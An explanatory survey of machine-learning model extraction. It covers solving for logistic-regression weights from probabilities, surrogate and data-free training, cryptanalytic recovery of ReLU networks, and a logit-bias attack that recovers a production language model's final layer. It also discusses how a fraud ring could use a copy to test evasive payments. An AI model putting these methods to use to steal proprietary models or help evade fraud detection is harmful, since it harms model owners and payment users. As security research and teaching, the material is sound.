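# Stealing a machine-learning model by querying it, or by taking its data, code or files

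## The parts of a machine-learning service and what counts as stealing its model

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. A machine-learning model is a function whose behaviour depends on stored numbers, called weights, that a computer fits to examples. Companies often keep the model on their own servers and sell its predictions, commonly for a fee per query, so customers can use it without having a copy. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences, dates the earliest paper on copying a model through its answers to 2005 and most of the research to 2016 or later.

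An attacker can also steal a model without querying it, by copying its training data, its code or the file that holds its weights. Access to these lets the attacker skip some or all of the work of reconstructing the model, depending on which of them the attacker has and what the copy is for.

### From payment records to a risk score

A fraud scorer, for example, takes a card payment from a payment company and returns a number for how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation*, a chapter of an online textbook with runnable code, prepares the data for a small fraud scorer. It starts from raw records of 1,754,155 simulated payments from April to September 2018, of which 14,681 are fraudulent. Each row gives a transaction number, a time, a customer number, a terminal (card reader) number, an amount and a label, which is 1 for fraud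 and 0 otherwise. The whole dataset is a download of about 28 megabytes.

Real payment records take up more space. The data behind the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* covers Belgian online payments in 2018, which came to around 400,000 a day, about 1,000 of them fraudulent. Half a year of those payments, at the same number of bytes per row, would take a little over a gigabyte. Stripe processes payments for millions of businesses, and *Shepherd*, a post by one of its engineers, puts the company's raw data at hundreds of terabytes. The label column takes longest to get, because a payment company learns of a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint. Outsiders rarely see such records. The Belgian data could not be shared, and when the handbook was written, the only public set of real card payments covered two days, with the features obscured.

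A model cannot do much with the raw rows. Customer 3548 is not "larger" than customer 1983, and a timestamp is not a quantity. Featurization code is the program that turns a raw input into the numbers the model reads, and in the handbook it makes 14 of them. Two mark weekends and nights. Six track the customer's number of payments and average spending over the last 1, 7 and 30 days, and six do something similar for the terminal, including a risk score:

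$$\text{risk}_w = \frac{F_{7+w} - F_7}{N_{7+w} - N_7}$$

$F_k$ and $N_k$ are the numbers of frauds and payments at that terminal in the last $k$ days, and $w$ is the window of 1, 7 or 30 days. The subtraction drops the most recent week, whose labels have not come in yet.

All of this takes only a few short functions, a few kilobytes of text, but they encode a good deal of knowledge about fraud. Stripe's *How we built it*, a 2023 account of its fraud-prevention product Radar, describes engineers who write investigation reports on past attacks, meet weekly to discuss what they have seen on the dark web, and turn the results into candidate features. Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment. Most of the handbook's features are averages and counts over stored history, so someone who copies the code without the history cannot compute what customer 3548 spent in the last thirty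 days. Stripe keeps such values in a separate store, which the live service reads at each payment.

The next step is training. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* writes the model as $h(x,\theta)$, where $x$ is the row of features and $\theta$ the weights, and training is the search for the $\theta$ that gives the smallest error on labelled payments. The training code and its settings stay on disk afterwards, usually with the table of features it ran on. That table can be very large. Stripe describes training sets with thousands of features and billions of rows, and even one billion rows of a thousand features take four terabytes at four bytes a number. The training run can still be short, and Radar's took less than two hours in 2023.

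The model file holds the learned $\theta$ and whatever is needed to run it. It is often small. A logistic regression, the simplest of the handbook's models, needs sixteen numbers: one weight each for the amount and the 14 new features, plus a constant. A much larger model, the image classifier that Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues attacked in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), has 193 million weights, or roughly 770 megabytes at four bytes each. Its owner had trained it on a billion labelled photographs, but the resulting file would fit on a memory stick.

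"The model" is a simplification, though, because a service of any size is likely to run several. Stripe's *Machine Learning Engineer, Radar*, a 2026 job listing, describes more than ten real-time deep-learning models that have to keep changing as fraudsters do. In 2025, Stripe had announced another model, trained on tens of billions of transactions, for use across its products. A copy of one model file would capture only part of such a service and would start to go out of date immediately.

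The last part is the public interface, which shows very little of the rest. According to Stripe's documentation for merchants, *Transaction risk prevention*, each assessed payment comes back with a risk level and, on certain plans, a score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or above means elevated risk, and 75 or above means high risk, which Radar blocks. The merchant sends a payment and Stripe computes the features itself, so a query is an attempt to charge someone or save a payment method. To measure how well its models perform, Stripe also alters the reported score for a small subset of payments, which adds some noise to the data of anyone training a model on those scores.

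### What outsiders can reach

An outsider who has only that interface has black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. How useful this access is depends on what the outputs contain. Jagielski and colleagues rank the possible outputs from least to most informative: the label alone, the label with its score, the top few answers with their scores, the scores of all answers, and the raw values (logits) from which the model computes those scores. Radar's interface is near the least informative end of this ranking. White-box access means knowing the model's architecture and weights.

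The target model is the secret model that the attacker wants to copy or imitate. A surrogate is a model that the attacker builds to stand in for the target; the literature also calls it a "substitute", "knockoff" or "clone". A pipeline artifact is anything stored while building or running the model: the training data, featurization code, training code, model file and logged outputs. Logged outputs count because a log of inputs and answers gives an attacker query results without the need to send any queries. An artifact is exposed when outsiders, or insiders who don't need access, can read it.

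The best figures on who can usually reach which part come from a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked them what third parties could access in one of their projects. The rows add up to less than 100% because 70 of the 271 completed only part of the questionnaire.

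| Part of the service | Third parties can reach it | Third parties cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Sending queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Reading outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

In the table, outsiders can query about five times as many of these models as they can simply take. The table may understate how many can be taken, because respondents reported only the access their companies allow third parties. That leaves out storage folders left open by mistake, as well as employees and contractors with a login. Permission to query is also often limited, with 15.6% of respondents allowing fewer than 100 queries. Another 15.5% allowed any number, and few fell in between.

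### Two reasons to want a copy

Jagielski and colleagues divide attackers into two groups by motive, theft and reconnaissance. In theft, the motive is economic, and the attacker wants a model that does the job without paying for the original or being held to its daily limits. For the fraud scorer, this attacker might be a rival payment company that doesn't want to spend years collecting labelled examples of fraud. In reconnaissance, the attacker wants a stand-in on which to plan an attack against the real service. An obvious example is a fraud ring that wants to test a thousand disguised payments in private and send only those that get past the stand-in.

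Disguised payments of that kind are adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. A stand-in also helps with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues adds a case that fits neither motive neatly. An attacker may want only a component of the model, such as a novel architecture, to use for another task. For a fraud scorer, that component would presumably be the list of features.

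### Four standards of success

The motives matter because they set different tests for the copy. Write $f$ for the target, $\hat f$ for the copy, and take $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, give the two usual measures, where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

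$$\text{Task accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big) \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

Task accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the right answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Two stricter standards are functional equivalence, which requires $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input $x$, including inputs no customer would send, and exact recovery, which requires the same architecture and the same weights, $\hat\theta = \theta$.

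A thief who wants a model to catch fraud needs task accuracy. Reproducing the target's mistakes doesn't help, and a copy that corrects a few of them is a better product. A fraud ring that wants a copy for reconnaissance needs fidelity, which means the copy must reproduce the target's mistakes too. Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’*, illustrate the difference with three lines drawn through a scatter of points of two kinds. The first line is the target's boundary, and it puts four points on the wrong side. The second runs at a slightly different angle but sorts every point as the first does, including the four errors, so it would suit the fraud ring. The third sorts every point correctly and would suit the thief.

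We can calculate how far the two measures can differ. Suppose the target labels each of 1,000 test inputs "fraud" or "genuine" and is right on 900. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the models is right whenever the copy disagrees with the target. Let $a$ be the number of disagreements where the target is right and $b$ the number where it is wrong. Then the copy is right on $900 - a + b$ inputs and agrees with the target on $1000 - a - b$.

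A copy that agrees with the target on 980 inputs has $a + b = 20$. If the target was right on all 20 disagreements, the copy is right on 880 inputs, and if the target was wrong on all 20, the copy is right on 920. High fidelity therefore restricts task accuracy to a fairly narrow range, here 88% to 92%. High accuracy restricts fidelity much less. A copy that is right on 930 inputs has $b - a = 30$. Agreement is highest, at 970, when $a = 0$ and $b = 30$. But $b$ can be as high as 100, the total number of the target's errors, in which case $a = 70$ and the two agree on only 830. Such a copy is more accurate than the original but poorly predicts what the original will do with any given payment.

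Accuracy can be misleading in fraud detection because fraud is rare. In the Belgian data, a program that labels every payment "genuine" is right on 399,000 of 400,000 payments, an accuracy of 99.75%, but it catches no fraud. Fidelity has the same defect. If the target flags 1,000 payments a day, this program still agrees with it on 99.75% of payments. The handbook therefore recommends measures such as the share of truly compromised cards among the 100 that the model ranks most suspicious each day, which was 15% for a simple logistic regression. Any percentage reported for a stolen model should also specify the inputs it was measured on. An attacker planning evasion cares about payments near the boundary between the two answers, and average agreement over ordinary payments may be a poor guide to those. The literature therefore also uses transferability, the share of adversarial examples built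 against the surrogate that also fool the target.

Functional equivalence implies perfect fidelity on any set of inputs. Hardly any attacker needs that much, though one who wants to inspect a network's internal workings for attributes it learned by accident might. Functional equivalence is also hard to test. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two neural networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

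Exact recovery is impossible through queries alone because many different model files produce the same answers. Most of the networks in this research use a unit called ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling everything that goes into such a unit doubles its output, so a network with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 gives the same answers as one with 4 and 1.5 (with the unit's constant doubled too). Reordering the units within a layer doesn't change the answers either. An attacker would need the model file itself to tell which version the owner has.

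Having the training data and code is not enough to produce a faithful copy either. Jagielski and colleagues trained a classifier repeatedly on the same labelled pictures of clothing. When they fixed both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that only small irregularities in the graphics chip's arithmetic remained, the copies agreed with the original on 93.7% of test pictures. With both left to chance, they agreed on 93.4% of test pictures and 67.1% of adversarial examples. Accuracy on the test set was about 90%. This is one small dataset, and other networks may retrain more or less consistently. Still, someone with the data and code can expect a model about as accurate as the target, which is all a thief wants, but less faithful than the fraud ring would hope for.

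### The claim that the files are easier to get

The claim to be tested is that an attacker can often obtain pipeline artifacts more easily than extract the model through its interface. The weakest form of this claim is uncontroversial. Grosse and colleagues treat model stealing as superseded when the model itself is accessible, and 4.1% of their respondents reported that third parties could access the model as well as its queries and outputs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues more broadly that, for some attacks on machine learning, the attacker can use other methods that involve no machine learning. It considers poisoning (tampering with training data), inversion (reconstructing training data) and evasion, but not extraction, so it supports the claim only by analogy. A Microsoft red-team exercise also provides a practical precedent,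 since it used stored artifacts to attack one of the company's own services.

The trouble is the word "easier", which runs together the price of an attempt, the chance that it works and the chance of getting caught. Grosse and colleagues assume that attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the cost. Spelled out, that means a route is worth trying when

$$pV > C + qL$$

where $V$ is the value of the copy, $p$ the probability of getting it, $C$ the cost of trying, $q$ the probability of detection and $L$ what detection would cost the attacker. Some invented numbers show why one word will not do. Let the copy be worth $50,000, and leave detection aside. An extraction that costs $5,000 and works nine times in ten has an expected gain of $40,000. A search for exposed files that costs $100 and succeeds one time in fifty has an expected gain of $900. The search is fifty times cheaper and, as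 an attacker's only plan, far worse. As something to try for an afternoon before paying for the extraction, it is an obvious choice. $V$ need not be the same on both routes either, since a model file meets all four standards and a surrogate may meet only the first.

The chance of detection also depends on how the model is stolen. Every query in an extraction arrives at the owner's own servers, usually under some account, and Jagielski and Papernot list the growing chance of detection as one reason for attackers to limit their queries. A file left in a public folder may leave the owner no trace of who downloaded it. Someone who takes the same file from inside the company's network may be recorded in access logs, and an employee who does so also risks losing their job.

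## Copying a model through queries alone

Each answer from the target model constrains its weights, because only some weights would have produced that answer. In black-box extraction, the attacker collects these constraints until they determine the weights, or until a surrogate model that satisfies them behaves enough like the target to be useful. The number of queries needed depends heavily on how much information each answer contains. A probability with sixteen digits can almost determine a weight by itself, while a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit.

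### Solving for the weights

The cheapest case is a logistic regression whose owner returns probabilities. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that an attacker can simply solve for it. A logistic regression with $d$ features multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the sum into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1:

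$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b)}}$$

The attacker chooses the $x$ values and sees $p$. The squeezing is reversible, so the attacker can undo it:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

This is a linear equation with $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the constant. Each query supplies one such equation, so finding all the unknowns takes at least $d+1$ queries, and $d+1$ are enough if no equation follows from the others.

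If a logistic regression model with two features returns 0.269 at $(0,0)$, 0.731 at $(1,0)$ and 0.182 at $(0,1)$, inverting the logistic function gives the weighted sums $-1$, $1$ and $-1.5$. At $(0,0)$ the sum is just $b$, so $b=-1$. At $(1,0)$ it is $w_1+b=1$, so $w_1=2$. At $(0,1)$ it is $w_2+b=-1.5$, so $w_2=-0.5$. After these three queries, the attacker can calculate the model's answer to any input without paying for another query. The fraud model in the Fraud Detection Handbook has sixteen parameters, so copying it would take sixteen queries, however many payments it was trained on.

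Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models they had trained on public datasets. For two-class models, they needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. They then attacked models of their own on two commercial services, and each copy matched its target on every input they tested.

| Service (2016) | Model | Data | Queries | Seconds |
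|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 |

The digits model has ten classes and 64 features, which gives the $10 \times (64+1) = 650$ queries in the table. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the copy cost about seven cents.

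Decision trees need a different method, because a tree has no smooth formula to invert. It sends each input through a series of threshold tests to an endpoint called a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence value. The credit tree had 26 leaves. Confidence values often differ between leaves, so the attacker can use them to tell which leaf an input reached. The attacker changes one feature at a time until the confidence value changes, then narrows down the threshold by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

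Small neural networks could also be copied, though less exactly. One with a single hidden layer of 20 units had 2,225 unknowns, and its equations were no longer linear, so Tramèr and colleagues had to search for a solution by gradual adjustment, which can settle on a wrong answer. With 2,225 queries, their copy matched the target on 98.7% of test inputs, and with 11,125, on 99.96%.

The method assumes that the attacker can set the features directly, which a fraud scorer like Radar does not allow. Amazon's service posed a mild version of this problem because it sorted numbers into bins before passing them to the model. Tramèr and colleagues found the bin edges by searching for inputs at which the output jumped, then solved the equations as before. This worked because each bin depended only on the input they sent. A feature that averages a customer's stored history would be much harder to reconstruct.

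Rounding the outputs also weakens the attack, but only if the rounding is severe. With two decimals, the model in the example above returns 0.27, 0.73 and 0.18, and the solution becomes $b=-0.995$, $w_1=1.989$ and $w_2=-0.522$, which is still a good copy. In the experiments, rounding to four or five decimals made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack somewhat, but it remained far better than anything possible with labels alone.

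Returning only labels hurts the attacker much more. The three queries in the example would return "genuine", "fraud" and "genuine", which fits infinitely many models. The attacker has to search for the boundary between the labels instead. The label changes at $x_1=0.5$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and halving the interval ten times locates that point to within a thousandth. Each boundary point gives an equation $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b=0$. Doubling $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ leaves all these equations true, so the attacker can recover the labels perfectly but not the scores.

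Lowd and Meek published this boundary search for spam filters in 2005. When Tramèr and colleagues used it on the two-class models, it took about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as solving the equations. Their own variant, which aimed for only 99% agreement, took 827. For models with more than two classes, having only labels raised the number of queries about a hundredfold, to 26,000 on average.

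The services and prices in these experiments are ten years old. The algebra still holds for any service that returns fine-grained probabilities from a model this simple and lets customers choose the model's input features.

### Training a surrogate on the answers

An attacker who cannot write down the equations can use the target to label training data instead. The attacker collects inputs, sends each one to the target, and trains a surrogate on the inputs and answers with ordinary training code. The surrogate need not have the target's architecture, so this works even when the attacker does not know what kind of model the target is. Tramèr and colleagues describe a refinement called adaptive retraining, which divides the queries into rounds. After each round, the attacker queries the target on new inputs where the surrogate is least certain, since those probably lie near the decision boundary.

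This more general method is less precise. For small neural networks that returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 108,200 queries per model, or 100 for each weight. The surrogates agreed with the targets on 99.2% of test inputs and 98.2% of inputs drawn at random from the whole feature space. When the same kinds of network returned probabilities, agreement exceeded 99.9% with about a twentieth as many queries. Choosing the queries adaptively had helped with simpler models but gave little benefit with these networks. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a network this way would save an attacker money compared with paying for predictions.

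An attacker who is planning evasion may not need an exact copy. Tramèr and colleagues cite a parallel project by Nicolas Papernot and others, which aimed for a surrogate that agreed with the target only about 80% of the time. Adversarial examples built against that surrogate still fooled the target with high probability. However, the randomness in training that Jagielski and colleagues measured probably prevents functional equivalence.

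Surrogate training also fails when the number of queries is tightly limited. A cap of 99 queries, which would be typical of the stricter companies in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, is enough to solve a logistic regression with up to 98 features, but far too few to copy a neural network from labels unless the attacker already has most of what is needed. The attacker's inputs also matter. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts these attacks by whether the attacker has inputs from the target's own domain, from another domain or none at all, and treats having none as the hardest case.

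### Inventing the inputs

In data-free extraction, the attacker has no real inputs and trains a second network, the generator, to make artificial ones. The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes a 2021 method by Truong and colleagues that alternates between making queries and fitting the surrogate, and a similar method called MAZE. The generator turns random numbers into images, which the attacker sends to the target, and the attacker trains the surrogate to give the same answers. The attacker then adjusts the generator so that the two models disagree more on its next images, because the surrogate has the most to learn from those, and repeats the process.

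Adjusting the generator is what uses up the queries. Let $L(x)$ measure the disagreement on image $x$. To increase it, the attacker needs to know how $L$ changes as each pixel changes. For the surrogate this is a routine calculation from the weights, but the target's weights are secret. The attacker can only nudge the image a small distance $\varepsilon$ in some random direction $u$, query again and compare:

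$$\text{slope along } u \approx \frac{L(x+\varepsilon u)-L(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

This is called zeroth-order optimization. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so measuring every slope would take 3,072 extra queries per image. Attackers instead measure the slope in a few random directions, which gives a poor estimate, so they have to take many small steps. Suppose each step uses 250 images with two queries per image, and training takes 10,000 steps. That comes to five million queries. Sending them one after another would take almost six days at a tenth of a second per query, the time Amazon took in 2016. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, it would take nearly fourteen years.

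Many of the early queries are also wasted. An untrained generator produces pure noise, as *DiMEx* (2026) points out, and a target's answers to noise reveal little about how it handles real pictures. Targets that return only labels are even harder to copy, because a small change to the input nearly always leaves the label unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) notes that MAZE and the method by Truong and colleagues were designed for targets that return probabilities. Later versions can work from labels alone, for instance by generating examples near the boundary and reusing them.

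The attacker also cannot tell when to stop. The surrogate's accuracy rises and falls as the generated images change during the attack. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, argue that this makes the usual methods impractical, because picking the best surrogate requires real test inputs, which the attacker is assumed not to have. Their method reduces the swings on four standard sets of small images.

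Recent attacks avoid the noisy start by using an image generator that is already trained. The diffusion-model attack from 2025 prompts Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, and sends each resulting picture to the target once, keeping only the label. It doesn't need to estimate slopes, so the number of queries equals the number of pictures. The attack is "data-free" only in a loose sense, because Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous collection of real images. The approach also helps only where a suitable generator exists. Using it against a fraud scorer, for example, would require a published generator of realistic card payments.

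### Finding where a ReLU network bends

The methods above only approximate deep networks. Cryptanalytic extraction aims to recover the actual weights, except for differences in scale and order that no query can detect. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, took the idea from attacks on ciphers in which the attacker changes an input slightly and studies how the output changes.

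Each ReLU unit is either off or linear, so the network's output forms a chain of straight segments as the attacker moves along a straight path through the inputs. Each corner in the chain is a critical point, where some unit switches on or off.

Suppose the target has one input $t$. It returns 1 at $t=0$, where its slope is 0, and 4 at $t=1$, where its slope is 6. The attacker measures each slope with a second query very close by. The straight lines through these two points with those slopes meet at $t=0.5$, at a height of 1. The attacker queries $t=0.5$, gets 1, and concludes that the interval contains a single corner. Any other answer would have meant more corners, and the attacker would have split the interval and tried again.

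The networks $1+3\,\text{ReLU}(2t-1)$ and $1+\text{ReLU}(6t-3)$ both have exactly this shape, and they differ only by a harmless rescaling. But a unit that switches off at $t=0.5$, while other units supply a constant slope of 6, produces an identical corner, so a corner shows the size of a unit's effect but not its sign.

With many inputs, the attacker approaches a corner from different directions $\Delta$ and measures how sharply the output bends in each. For a unit in the first layer with incoming weights $A$, the bend is $c\,|A\cdot\Delta|$, where $c$ is an unknown scale. Comparing the bends across directions gives the ratios between the weights, called the unit's signature. A separate step finds the sign. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate what the second layer receives for any input and repeat the procedure there. Attacks in 2026 still follow this layer-by-layer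 loop, as *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes.

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues copied a 100,000-parameter network, trained to read handwritten digits, using about three million queries and less than an hour of computation. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than $2^{-25}$, or about 0.00000003. But the time needed to find the sign of each unit's weights grew exponentially with the number of units, which limited the attack to shallow networks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a faster way to find the signs and reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units each, about 1.2 million parameters in total.

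That figure needs correcting because, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep*, the 2023 experiments took the signatures as given, and in practice no one could recover signatures past the third layer. Corners from deeper layers were repeatedly mistaken for corners of the layer under attack, and the equations for deeper units often contained too little information to solve. Liu and colleagues fixed both problems well enough to run the whole attack on a network with eight hidden layers of only eight units each. For the digit-reading version, with fewer than 7,000 parameters, this took roughly 300 million queries and just under two hours. They recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output, but the missing ones still mattered on a quarter of the input space, so the copy was precise only on the rest.

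With sixteen units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to numerical precision, because small errors in each layer's weights carry over into the next. They also assume that the target computes in 64-bit arithmetic and returns its raw, unrounded output. In the toy example, if the attacker measures a slope of 6 with two inputs a millionth apart, the outputs differ by 0.000006. A service that reports five decimals would return a difference of either 0 or 0.00001, so the attacker would calculate a slope of 0 or 10. The attacker must also know the architecture and be free to send any input, including ones that look like random noise.

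If the model returns only labels, the attacker can't measure slopes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) explains that the attacker can still find points on the boundary between two labels, but that such a point doesn't reveal whether a particular unit is on or off. Its attack worked on limited models and took exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) got around this by studying the boundary's shape. The boundary is also made of flat pieces, and it bends wherever it crosses a point at which a unit switches on or off. The attacker collects many of these bends, records which way the boundary faces on each side, and works out which bends belong to the same unit.

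In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) disputed that the number of queries this attack needs grows only moderately with the size of the network. A unit that is always on leaves no bend to find, because it never switches, but its weights still affect everything after it. In their experiments on trained networks, some units switched so rarely that the number of queries needed to catch them switching would grow exponentially with depth. They proposed inferring such a unit's weights from bends that units in the next layer cause.

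Ito, Miura and Todo presented the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (September 2026). They found the units' signs by comparing angles at bends they had already collected, so this step required no new queries. They attacked networks with four or six hidden layers of sixteen units each and recovered every unit except those that never or almost never switch on.

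| Attack | Answers used | Network | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw outputs | Shallow, 100,000 parameters | 3 million |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Raw outputs | 8 hidden layers of 8 units | 300 million |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels only | 4 hidden layers of 16 units | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels only | 6 hidden layers of 16 units | 106 billion |

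The copies from 2026 gave the same label as their targets on 98.5% to 100% of random-noise inputs. Noise rarely activates the units that the attack missed. Real pictures may activate them more often, so agreement on real pictures could be lower. Cost is a bigger problem. At Amazon's old price, 5.3 billion queries would cost about $530,000 and 106 billion would cost more than $10 million, for networks of roughly 14,000 parameters that a student could train on a laptop.

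*Normal Alignment* (2026) offers another improved way of finding signs from labels. It may reduce the number of queries, but not by much on its own, because nearly all the queries in the experiments by Ito and colleagues went into collecting bends. Other researchers are widening the range of targets. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists new attacks on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and describes label-only extraction of a common variety, those with max pooling, as an open problem. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the case in which the attacker does not know the architecture. None of the models extracted in this line of work is close to the size of a commercial model.

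### The last layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why these attacks don't work on language models. The models' inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts. The models also use units other than ReLU, and components such as attention that the attacks cannot handle. They are much larger, and their services return numbers of limited precision. Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output end and extracted the last layer.

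For each prompt, a language model computes a list of $h$ numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$ to get a logit, or raw score, for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is 4,096.

This mismatch leaves a trace in the outputs. Imagine a model with $h=2$ and a vocabulary of three tokens, whose last layer outputs the two hidden numbers and their sum. It can return $(1,2,3)$ or $(2,1,3)$ or $(4,1,5)$, but never $(1,1,5)$. All of its outputs lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and after two different answers every further answer is a combination of those two. In general, if the attacker puts the logits from $n$ prompts side by side in a matrix $Q$, and $H$ holds the corresponding hidden states, then

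$$Q = WH \quad\text{and}\quad \text{rank}(Q) \le h$$

The rank is the number of independent directions in $Q$. The attacker adds prompts until the rank stops rising, and its final value is $h$. Rounding errors make every column look slightly independent, so in practice the attacker looks for a sudden drop from large directions to negligible ones. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the drop came at 2,047.

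The attacker can also recover $W$ from the same matrix, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible $h \times h$ matrix $G$. For any such $G$, a model with last layer $WG$ and hidden states $G^{-1}H$ gives the same logits.

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the output. Together these were enough. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five next to the token $R$ that would have come first anyway. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that come back, then

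$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

gives the logit $z_i$ of each lifted token relative to that of $R$. Each query reveals four logits, and repeating this across the vocabulary rebuilds the full list for one prompt.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers ran the attack on five of its models as they stood on January 1, 2024. Finding the hidden size cost $1 for ada and $2 for babbage, and recovering the entire last layer cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the size, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct.

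These are low prices for exact weights from a production system, but the last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total, and it can't produce text by itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer below.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them, so the published attack either no longer works or costs more. The paper suggests several such changes, including removing the bias feature, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. The last change raises the cost about tenfold but does not stop the attack. An attacker can still adjust a token's bias until it just overtakes the top token, and the bias needed to do so gives the gap between the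 two logits. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit. The rank argument still applies to any model whose vocabulary is larger than its hidden state, so the last layer's protection now depends on how much of the logits an interface lets customers reconstruct and how many queries it allows.

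## How much the attacker must already know about the data

An attacker who trains a surrogate needs inputs to send to the target. Most published attacks assume the attacker has in-distribution data, meaning inputs like those the target was trained on and receives from customers, or at least something similar. For a fraud scorer, these would be real card payments. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) argues that this assumption accounts for most of the attacks' success, and that researchers often exaggerate the threat because the attacker's costs end up comparable to the owner's.

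They argue that copying a model to save money makes sense only if the copy costs less than building a model from scratch. To succeed with few queries, an attacker needs in-distribution inputs, which can be expensive. Without them, the attack needs a very large number of queries, which also cost money. An attacker who already has the inputs gets little from the target except labels, and may be able to buy those more cheaply elsewhere.

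### The price of a stolen label

Building a model means collecting examples, labelling them and training on them. Shafran and colleagues leave training out of their formula, which has extraction pay off when

$$n(pl+cc) > n_a(pl_a+cc_a)$$

The left side is the owner's cost, where $n$ is the number of examples, $pl$ the price of one label and $cc$ the cost of collecting one example. On the right, $n_a$ is the number of queries the attacker sends, $pl_a$ the price of one answer from the target and $cc_a$ the cost of obtaining one input.

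They apply this to CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories. It is the standard test in this field. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers, and 38 of them used it. Labelling all of it would cost $2,000 at Google's prices or $2,400 at Amazon's price of $0.04 per label. The photographs count as free, since anyone can download pictures of dogs and trucks.

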